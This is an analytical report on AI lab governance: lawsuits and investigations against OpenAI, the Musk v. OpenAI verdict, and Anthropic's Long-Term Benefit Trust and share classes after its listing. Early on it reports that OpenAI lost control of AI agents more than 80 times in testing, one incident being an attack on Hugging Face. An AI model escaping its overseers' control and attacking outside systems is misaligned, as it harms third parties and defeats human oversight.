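Bonta opened a formal investigation into the incident and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His office was already investigating OpenAI by July, when Bracy wrote that it had confirmed this in reply to a public records request.

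On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI Group and the Foundation, mainly for misleading and endangering the public. He brought the claims under state laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, not under the restructuring agreement. By suing the Foundation, California is trying to hold the nonprofit responsible for a failure at the company it was supposed to supervise.

OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Many of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor. In late July OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. Even so, OpenAI's public statements left out about two-thirds of the incidents.

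The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation. It alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The complaint and OpenAI's published account also differ on how OpenAI discovered the attack. OpenAI wrote that its own monitoring led it to the problem and that it then notified Hugging Face. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of the problem only when Hugging Face told it.

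OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He called OpenAI's response "extensive and transparent" and said the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. Other labs do have similar problems, but that does not answer the charge that OpenAI assured the public its tests were under control when they weren't. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

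### The campaigners' Report Card

In October 2026, a year after the settlement, EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that had asked the SEC to pause OpenAI's listing, published its *OpenAI Report Card*. According to the Economic Security Project, the coalition had also asked Bonta in May to get an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and to review whether the Foundation was protected against conflicts of interest. The coalition is campaigning for tighter control of OpenAI, so its Report Card is best read as an argument against the company, though it supports many of its charges with links to court documents and news reports.

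EyesOnOpenAI concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It called the overlap between the boards a structural conflict of interest, while OpenAI says the overlap prevents "fragmented governance". EyesOnOpenAI also thought Christiano's appointment looked like a publicity move during the uproar over Hugging Face, but a company that only wanted good publicity could have chosen someone less likely to cause it trouble.

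The coalition also alleges "a pattern of self-dealing", based largely on documents from Musk's lawsuit. Altman has more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, including roughly $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that has been negotiating to sell OpenAI power. About two months after the settlement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all own shares. Taylor runs Sierra, a software company that builds on OpenAI's models. A congressional committee is investigating Altman's dealings, and ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to examine them before OpenAI lists its shares.

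In September, before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain reported that six of the Foundation's ten directors had business ties to OpenAI or its market. It listed Altman, Taylor and D'Angelo; Adebayo Ogunlesi, whose investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres; and Vélez and Vince, whose banks are OpenAI customers.

In OpenAI's favour, Altman is the only director who works for the company. The settlement requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but it lets that board decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence. A contract with a company that a director partly owns can be fair if directors without a stake approve it on normal terms. But OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders cannot check whether that happened with the Cerebras contract.

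Most of these investments gain value when OpenAI grows, so a director who owns part of a chip supplier, for example, has a personal reason to oppose a long pause in training. The settlement bars directors from considering such interests when they make safety decisions, but it is hard to tell whether they comply.

The coalition says OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission, a change that probably has little legal effect. Its claim that OpenAI has "dismantled safety teams since" is partly wrong.

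EyesOnOpenAI lists four teams: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. OpenAI closed the first two in 2024, well before the restructuring. When it broke up AGI Readiness that October, the team's leader said the staff were being "distributed among other teams" (Fortune, 2024).

The coalition also wrote that OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, "right before" the Hugging Face incident. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI dissolved the team at the end of July, after the attack, and gave its work to existing teams. OpenAI denied on 18 August that it had disbanded the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The two accounts might describe the same reorganisation, but the public evidence does not show which is more accurate.

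Kolter had told the court in May that other teams were continuing some of the research from the two teams closed in 2024, and that several groups, including Preparedness, still worked on safety. The trial update *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) gives the total. "Dismantled" is therefore too strong. Moving researchers to other teams can still weaken oversight, because a researcher on a product team usually reports to a manager with a launch date to meet, rather than to a safety leader whose job is to object.

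The coalition's last complaint is that the reforms OpenAI made after the attack remain voluntary. OpenAI seems to agree that voluntary measures are not enough, since it wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asking for a stronger state AI law with shutdown controls and independent audits. Such a law would apply regardless of how closely the Foundation's board oversaw safety.

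## Musk v. OpenAI and who can hold a lab to its word

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million in its early years and left its board in February 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, claiming that they had taken his money for a charity and used it to build a business. OpenAI (2026) counted 26 original claims in a court filing, of which only a few survived until the trial in April 2026. The jury's verdict covered three:

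- **Breach of charitable trust:** OpenAI accepted donations for a charitable purpose and then used them for something else.
- **Unjust enrichment:** the defendants kept gains that it would be unfair to let them keep.
- **Aiding and abetting:** Microsoft knowingly helped OpenAI to breach the trust.

Musk's side had some good evidence. OpenAI's founding announcement in 2015 promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2017 Brockman wrote in his private diary that "maybe we should just flip to a for-profit", and at trial he had to read entries from the diary to the jury. The Florida Attorney General's Office quotes both statements in its *Complaint* (2026), from a separate case against OpenAI.

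OpenAI answered that it had never promised to stay purely nonprofit and that Musk's donations had no conditions attached. It also said that Musk had wanted control. In early 2018 he proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or merging OpenAI into Tesla, and his co-founders refused. These proposals make it hard to believe that Musk objected to profit on principle, although OpenAI could still have broken a promise to him.

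Musk also owns a competitor, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. He testified that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train its own. xAI separately sued OpenAI over trade secrets, but a judge dismissed the case in June 2026, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Any court order that slowed OpenAI would have helped xAI, whether or not it helped the public. But few people without a commercial motive could have afforded to fight OpenAI and Microsoft for two years.

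### What Musk asked for

Although Musk accused OpenAI of "stealing a charity", in January 2026 he sought more than $100 billion for himself from its nonprofit. His expert multiplied the value of OpenAI's business by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the portion of the nonprofit's value that the expert credited to Musk's donations. The result was more than 2,600 times what Musk had given, whereas OpenAI had capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Paying that much would have used up most of the nonprofit's stake in the business.

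Three weeks before the trial, Musk changed his request and asked for the money to go back to the nonprofit. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs, take Altman off the nonprofit's board, undo the October 2025 restructuring, and supervise OpenAI's future product releases and fundraising. OpenAI called the change a "legal ambush". Reports of the total range from $134 billion in The Decoder (2026) to more than $180 billion in Capital Brief.

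### The verdict and the appeal

On 18 May 2026 a jury of nine found unanimously that Musk had waited too long to sue. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jurors deliberated for only two hours.

People have a fixed number of years to bring a claim. OpenAI tried to prove that any harm to Musk happened before the cut-off dates for his three counts, which The American Bazaar gives as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021. The first two dates are exactly three and two years before Musk filed his case in federal court. According to Capital Brief, the jury found that he had known about the conduct he complained of as far back as 2021.

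The verdict form contained only questions about timing, and nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had promised to stay a nonprofit or had betrayed its mission. Even a verdict on those questions might have settled little about safety, because Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that the risk of AI wiping out humanity was outside the scope of the trial.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. It is unclear whether he has. xAI filed a notice of appeal in July, but that was in its trade secrets case (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk's chances look poor, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said in court that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported this finding (Fortune, 2026). If he won, he would probably get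 only a new chance to argue that OpenAI broke its promises.

Time limits on lawsuits make it hard to enforce a mission that is weakened gradually. OpenAI moved away from its original structure in steps between 2019 and 2025. A donor who sued in 2019 could have shown little harm, but one who waited until the change was obvious risked missing the deadline.

The 2025 restructuring was recent enough to challenge. In November 2024, Musk asked the court to block an early version of it, and the judge refused. Musk did not try to block the version that the attorneys general later negotiated. His nonprofit expert, David Schizer, testified that he was concerned about "earlier" restructurings, not that one.

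The lawsuit was still useful to the public because much of the evidence about Microsoft's profit caps and Altman's 2023 firing comes from documents and testimony that Musk's lawyers obtained.

### Who can enforce the mission

Musk got to trial by claiming that OpenAI had wronged him personally. He had also brought three claims on behalf of the nonprofit, but Gonzalez Rogers dismissed them because he lacked standing, the legal right to bring them. The table gives a simplified account of who can sue a lab like OpenAI, and for what.

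| Who may sue | What they must prove | What a court could order |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | The lab accepted their gift on certain terms and broke them | Repayment, or use of the gift as agreed |
| Attorneys general, under charity law | Directors breached their duties or misused charitable assets | Removal of directors, return of assets, a halt to a deal |
| Shareholders of a public benefit corporation | Directors failed to balance profit, the public benefit and other interests | A halt to the decision, or a new one |
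| Investors misled by the company | A false or misleading statement mattered and cost them money | Damages |
| Consumer protection authorities | A statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers | Changes to the product, and often penalties or refunds |

Donors may have few ways to hold a lab to its word. When Musk asked for the money to go to the nonprofit, OpenAI argued that he was again suing on its behalf, which the judge had already told him he could not do. If OpenAI is right, a donor can sue to get money from the charity but not to protect it. A donor with a signed agreement that lists conditions and gives a right to enforce them would be in a much stronger position than Musk, who relied on promises that OpenAI denied making. Former staff have even fewer options. Twelve filed a brief in April 2025 saying that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots, but only in support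 of Musk's case.

Attorneys general have the strongest powers over a nonprofit. OpenAI pointed out that under California law only a fellow director, a minimum number of the nonprofit's members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a director. California's attorney general had brought both of the cases that Musk's lawyers cited to support their request. OpenAI also objected that Musk's plan would displace the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were already supervising the nonprofit.

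But an attorney general can choose not to sue, and the public cannot force one to act. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's case in April 2025 and later accepted the restructuring with conditions. Voters can also replace an attorney general with someone who cares less about AI.

Shareholders of a public benefit corporation must together meet Delaware's ownership threshold before they can sue. Because OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, they would need about $17 billion of stock at its $852 billion valuation. Microsoft easily owns enough, but it has little reason to sue while OpenAI is making so much money. The Foundation also owns enough, but nine of its eleven directors would be suing a board on which they sit. Even a shareholder who cared about safety would struggle to win, since Delaware law gives directors so much discretion, and the directors would probably not have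 to pay damages themselves.

**Misled investors** will matter more once the labs list their shares. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue over an important false statement in the offering documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For most other statements, investors must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

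Suppose OpenAI told investors that its Safety and Security Committee reviews every major model before release, but then released one without that review. If the news made the share price fall, investors would have a good case. They would have a much weaker case over a statement that safety is "core to our mission", because courts generally treat such language as too vague to rely on. They also could not sue if the public was harmed but the share price did not fall. Damages would compensate investors, and would protect the public only by making the company more careful about what it says or does.

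### Safety claims made to users

OpenAI also makes safety claims to the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT. Governments can challenge those claims without proving that OpenAI breached its charitable mission, because the basic question in consumer protection law is whether a company treated its customers unfairly or misled them. California took a similar approach in its lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident.

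Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office says in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that the company concealed serious risks and released a product that encourages self-harm and violence. The office is also running a criminal investigation, after prosecutors read conversations between ChatGPT and a gunman who killed two people at Florida State University.

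In its complaint, Florida treats OpenAI's mission as advertising. OpenAI's website describes safety as "core to our mission", and Florida alleges that this was one of the ways the company falsely assured the public that ChatGPT was safe. OpenAI could reply that the phrase is too vague to mislead anyone, but Florida also makes more specific allegations. It claims that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a long-term safety team but provided only 1% to 2%, and that the company gave its GPT-4o model one week of safety evaluation instead of months in order to launch a day before Google. Much of this comes from press reports, so Florida will have to support it with documents or witnesses.

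Under Florida's law, a deceptive act is one "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to that consumer's detriment. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each violation if OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive or unfair. If a court found one violation for each of a million users, the maximum total would be $10 billion, though a court could count far fewer violations.

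Florida is also suing Altman personally, and the OpenAI Foundation as the parent that governs the business and sets its safety mission. The more convincingly the Foundation claims to control OpenAI's safety decisions, the easier it may be for Florida to hold it responsible for them.

On 12 June, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of state attorneys general. This came days after OpenAI filed to list its shares, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* reports that the subpoena covers advertising, health data, the treatment of children, safety policies and sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear). OpenAI said it was cooperating and took the concerns "seriously", as Bloomberg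 Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported.

After the Hugging Face attack, a group of state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. They told it to stop the tests that had led to the attack until it showed that it could run them safely. Alabama then issued a subpoena under its deceptive trade practices law, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). These laws may be hard to apply to the attack, since Hugging Face was not a customer whom OpenAI had misled about ChatGPT. The states could instead argue that OpenAI misled its own users about how well it controlled its models.

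On 14 October, eight more states each sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse the company of hurting children and deceiving adults, for example by giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging paranoia (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

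OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", such as parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that no system can be perfect. It wants states to adopt rules for the whole industry rather than for one company, and it later complained that California's lawsuit singled it out.

The eight states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A state court might well decide that this restriction goes too far for a consumer case. If the court granted it, OpenAI's research would face a stricter limit than any its nonprofit is publicly known to have imposed.

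States have already used these laws to change how a large technology company behaves. In August 2026, Meta agreed to strengthen safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement over harm to children.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. On 14 October it subpoenaed documents from each company, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026) but would not comment further.

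Axios reported later in October that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can order the company to stop and then fine it for disobeying. These orders often last 20 years.

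Consumer protection law has two advantages over the other routes. Governments can use it without owning shares or proving what OpenAI promised its donors, and it applies to Google as much as to a lab with a nonprofit parent. But it can discourage labs from making the specific promises that outsiders most need. If OpenAI had never announced how much computing power it would devote to safety, Florida could not accuse it of falling short.

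## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its stock market listing

Anthropic's main protection against pressure from investors is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company but elect most of its board. Anthropic created the trust in 2023, when the company was still private. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that valued the company at roughly $1.4 trillion. As part of the listing, the company's seven founders received a majority of the ordinary shareholder vote.

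The trust and the founders now share control of the board. If they fell out, the result would probably depend on a single director.

### The 2023 design

In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic argued that ordinary corporate governance works badly when a company can do great harm to outsiders. Customers and suppliers can bargain with an AI lab, but the general public has no contract with it and cannot charge it for the risks it creates. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation already allowed its directors to weigh those risks against profit. The trust was meant to give them a reason to do so, because it would appoint most of them.

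The trust owns a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the details as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain them in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust would choose one of the five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic raised enough money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years.

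Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, though they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive first. Trustees serve one-year terms and can serve any number of them.

The LTBT is a purpose trust, so someone must be able to hold the trustees to its terms. The trust agreement gives that right to Anthropic and to groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough, but the trustees might have to oppose these same parties.

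Anthropic called the trust an experiment and left itself a way out. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make major changes to it:

- The trustees and the shareholders agree.
- The trustees and the directors agree. This route was available only until the trust could elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough majority of shareholders votes for the change, whether or not the trustees consent.

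The last of these, the failsafe, required a majority that was due to rise as the trust gained power, but neither Anthropic's announcement nor the lawyers' account gives a figure. The figure matters a great deal, because a few large investors might reach 60% but would struggle to reach 90%. The law professor Jesse Fried worried in Fortune (2026) that guardians whom nobody can easily remove could do a company unlimited damage. A failsafe does answer that worry, but the trustees could never be sure how far they could go before shareholders used it.

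### The trustees and the directors they chose

Only one of the first five trustees, Neil "Buddy" Shah, still serves. He chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Another original trustee, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Shah's current colleagues are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs joined in October 2026. The fifth seat has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

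Anthropic's board now has seven seats, and the trust has had the right to fill four of them since February 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, works out who elected each director. The trust's directors are Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The other three are Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president; and Yasmin Razavi, a venture capitalist elected by investors.

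Jay Kreps, a software executive, held the trust's fourth board seat until he resigned in May 2026. The seat was still empty in late October, when Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors. Because Narasimhan had joined in April, directors chosen by the trust held a majority for only weeks.

With the seat vacant, a disagreement between the three directors from the trust and the other three would have tied the vote. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken the tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

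### The listing and the five classes of stock

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026) and announced two days later that it and a few existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion of them (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of stock privately. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales.

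Anthropic has five classes of stock. The table is based mainly on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of the prospectus.

| Class | Votes | Economic rights | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full | The public, the founders and other shareholders |
| N | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google |
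| T (a single share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| F (a single share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None | A company owned by the seven founders |
| E | Only on certain limited matters | None | Employees other than the founders |

The general vote covers most shareholder decisions, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. The founders win it whenever they agree. If most of them cannot agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

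New shares do not dilute the founders' 50.1%, and it doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported, so together they own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Amazon and Google own about 28% between them but have no general vote, because they hold Class N stock. (This has nothing to do with OpenAI's Class N stock, through which the OpenAI Foundation controls the board.)

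Founders of technology companies often keep most of the votes. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic is unusual because founders with a majority of the general vote still cannot elect most of the board.

The founders did, however, gain control of one board seat at the listing. Anthropic had created the seat in 2023 so that its investors would be directly represented "into the future". It is now filled by the general vote, so the founders choose who holds it.

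### Electing one of the trust's directors

The trust can appoint and remove the directors in three of its four seats by voting its Class T share, without anyone else's approval.

The fourth seat is harder to fill. The trust nominates a "designated" director, but the nominating committee of Anthropic's board can refuse the nominee. The decision then goes to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. The same procedure applies if the trust wants to remove that director without alleging misconduct. The employees presumably vote through their Class E stock, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described before the filing as a tie-breaker on some issues.

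The Associated Press expects the founders to control the nominating committee (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). One of them, Daniela Amodei, sits on it. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic counts as one because the trust elects most of its board. The trust's power over the board therefore made it possible for a founder to sit on the committee, which can reject the trust's nominee.

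In a serious disagreement, then, the trust and the founders can each count on filling three seats. If enough employees side with the founders, they can together stop the trust from putting its preferred person in the seventh seat. The founders would not need to fill that seat themselves, because leaving it empty would tie the board, and the chief executive would decide if Anthropic kept its old rule on ties.

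Nobody knows how employees would vote. They might well side with the founders, as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in 2023, and they own stock that a long delay could make less valuable. But many people chose to work at Anthropic because of its reputation for caution, and voting on one director would be a much smaller step than threatening to resign, as OpenAI's staff did.

### Approving a merger

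Under Delaware's default rule, the directors must approve a merger first, and then shareholders holding a majority of all the votes that could be cast must approve it. A company's charter can require more than this.

Four votes are a majority on Anthropic's full board, so the trust's four directors could together stop a merger from reaching the shareholders. If one of them sided with the three directors the founders elect, the merger would go to the shareholders, and the founders could approve it alone because Class F carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders could also block any merger, even if every other shareholder wanted it.

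No outside bidder can therefore buy Anthropic without the founders' consent. If the founders want a sale, the trust can stop it only if all four of its directors oppose it, and may not be able to stop it at all while the designated director's seat is empty.

Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors could also turn down a high bid from a buyer they distrusted. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that Twitter's directors did not have that freedom when Elon Musk bid for the company in 2022.

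### Changing or ending the trust

The trust has no end date, but shareholders may still be able to end it against the trustees' wishes. loops found no way for them to do this in the charter in force before the listing. Under that charter, turning Class T stock into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholders. The failsafe allowing shareholders to override the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

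Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees support them. The rule on the designated director supports a narrow version of this claim, which is that founders and employees can together prevent the trust from using its fourth seat as it likes. The trust needs that seat for a majority.

A broader version of the claim is that founders and employees can vote to rewrite or abolish the trust. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) is consistent with this, as its description of Class E mentions employee votes on "specified protections". But the broader version is less certain than the narrow one, because employees can vote "only on certain limited matters". That could also mean they can veto changes to the trust, which would let them protect it from the founders.

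Anthropic wrote the 2023 failsafe to protect investors from the trustees, but the founders' new voting power would make it mainly a tool for the founders, if it still exists and counts votes in the ordinary way. The Class A shares carry 49.9% of the vote in total, so outside shareholders could never reach a majority, let alone a supermajority, without the founders. If the threshold were two-thirds, the founders would need another 16.6 percentage points, or about a third of the Class A votes, and they already own some of those shares.

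The founders would also gain the most from using it, because they could fill all seven board seats if the trust's four passed to the general vote. Anthropic would remain a public benefit corporation if the trust ended, and its directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes. But those provisions are hard for anyone to enforce in court.

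### When the founders leave

The founders' special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. At least five would have to leave for that to happen, which could take decades.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. It would be stronger, with four seats and no organised bloc of founders to contest them. But the Class A shareholders would then hold the entire general vote, including the election of three directors and the final say on a merger. They might also be able to use the failsafe. So although the founders threaten the trust's independence, they are also its main protection against outside investors.

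Anthropic plans to split its board into three groups once the founders' share is gone. Directors will serve three-year terms, with only about a third up for election each year. Many companies once used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, but most large US companies have since dropped it because it also makes directors less responsive to shareholders.

### What the trustees can do about a dangerous model

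Popular AI notes, citing the prospectus, that the trust has no authority over Anthropic's strategy or daily management. The trust elects directors, who supervise the executives who decide when to release a model.

Suppose the trustees believe that Anthropic is about to release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but the founders disagree. The trustees can warn the executives and urge the directors to act. If their own directors refuse, they can replace three of them at once, which gives them three of the seven votes. To order a delay, they would still need the designated director or one of the founders' directors to agree. Gadinis likewise told Ortutay that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority".

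OpenAI's structure is more direct on paper because its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release without replacing anyone. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Liddell and Narasimhan. The trustees chose both and can remove them. That power over the directors who follow these risks most closely could matter more in practice than a formal vote.

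Anthropic must tell the trustees in advance about certain actions that could greatly change the company or its business. loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of Anthropic's shares. Neither would cover the ordinary launch of a new version of Claude. A separate agreement lets the trustees request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding an expense far greater than the benefit.

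This is a broad right, and it would have been useful to OpenAI's old board in 2022 and 2023. But the trustees have to know what to ask for, and they are further from the research than the OpenAI leaders who missed the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack.

The rights that Anthropic and its lawyers have described give the trust advance notice, not vetoes. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, goes further and describes the trust as able to block important decisions. The trust could do so through its directors if it had enough of them.

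### What a delay would cost

Anthropic has committed to pay its suppliers about $70.7 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, and a total of around $900 billion over a much longer period, nearly all for computing. Zinner calculates that Google is offering another $10 billion of financing, with conditions. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie some of its funding to revenue targets. A long delay to an important model could therefore reduce both Anthropic's income and its access to finance.

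Anthropic's suppliers have also become shareholders. Broadcom sells Anthropic computing equipment, offers to lend it money to pay for that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November. Such companies fit the description of "superstakeholders", who can pressure a board without votes. Zinner adds, fairly, that there is no evidence of a supplier using its contracts to pressure a board.

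Anthropic is better prepared for a delay than OpenAI was in 2023. It had about $131 billion before the listing, by Mowshowitz's count, and the $117 billion it raised would alone cover the commitments due in the first year. The board could hold back a model for six months and still pay the company's bills, but staff and shareholders might not accept the delay.

### The case for the trust

Public shareholders cannot force Anthropic to release a product sooner, elect a director against the founders' wishes, or sell the company to a bidder who promises to cut its safety budget. Investors bought about $94 billion of stock on those terms. Anthropic warned them in its prospectus that holders of Class A stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote.

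The trustees also have less reason than OpenAI's directors to want growth. Halting a model could shrink the OpenAI Foundation's endowment, but Anthropic's trust owns only one share, with no economic rights. Its trustees can choose a director who will slow the company down without making the trust poorer. This design is clearly better than OpenAI's for an overseer who has to make expensive decisions.

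Cuéllar's move from the trust to an executive job weakens this argument somewhat. A trustee who hopes to work for Anthropic later has a personal reason to stay on good terms with its founders, even without owning stock. There is no sign that Cuéllar did anything improper as a trustee. Requiring former trustees to wait a few years before joining the company would remove the doubt.

The trust has existed for more than three years, during which Anthropic raised very large sums from investors who might have preferred to abolish it. The trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board before the four-year deadline, and Anthropic kept the trust in place when it listed its shares. That is a better record than that of OpenAI's profit caps, which OpenAI removed before they limited anyone's return.

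### The case against it

The founders now provide most of the protection against outside shareholders. They hold 50.1% of the general vote with or without the trust, which is enough to keep investors from taking over. The trust adds a safeguard only when the founders themselves want to take a risk they shouldn't, which is when its power is weakest.

This makes the trust weaker evidence for Anthropic's safety claims. Investors gave up power when they accepted the trust in 2023, and again in 2026 when Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' voting control. The founders gained power through the listing. This will reassure people who already trust Dario Amodei and the other founders, but it gives others little new reason to trust them.

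The trustees' expertise is a second weakness. Anthropic says they have expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise", but none of the four is best known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Bernanke is an expert on financial crises, and Stubbs has advised the US government on defence and technology. They could probably recognise a badly run company, but it is less clear that they could tell whether Anthropic's engineers had tested a model properly, or which of the engineers' answers to doubt.

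The directors the trust has chosen are no more specialised than the trustees, which weakens the argument that trustees only need to choose good directors. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan have run very large companies or managed their finances, and the trust has yet to appoint anyone from AI safety research to the board. Appointing a safety researcher to one of the vacant seats would be an obvious first step.

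Leaving board seats vacant is harder to excuse than choosing the wrong people. The trust went at least five months without filling the one seat that would have given its directors a majority, while Anthropic was rewriting its charter for the listing. Finding a director for a company this size takes time, and the trustees may have had good reasons that they kept private. From outside, though, they do not seem to have considered the majority urgent.

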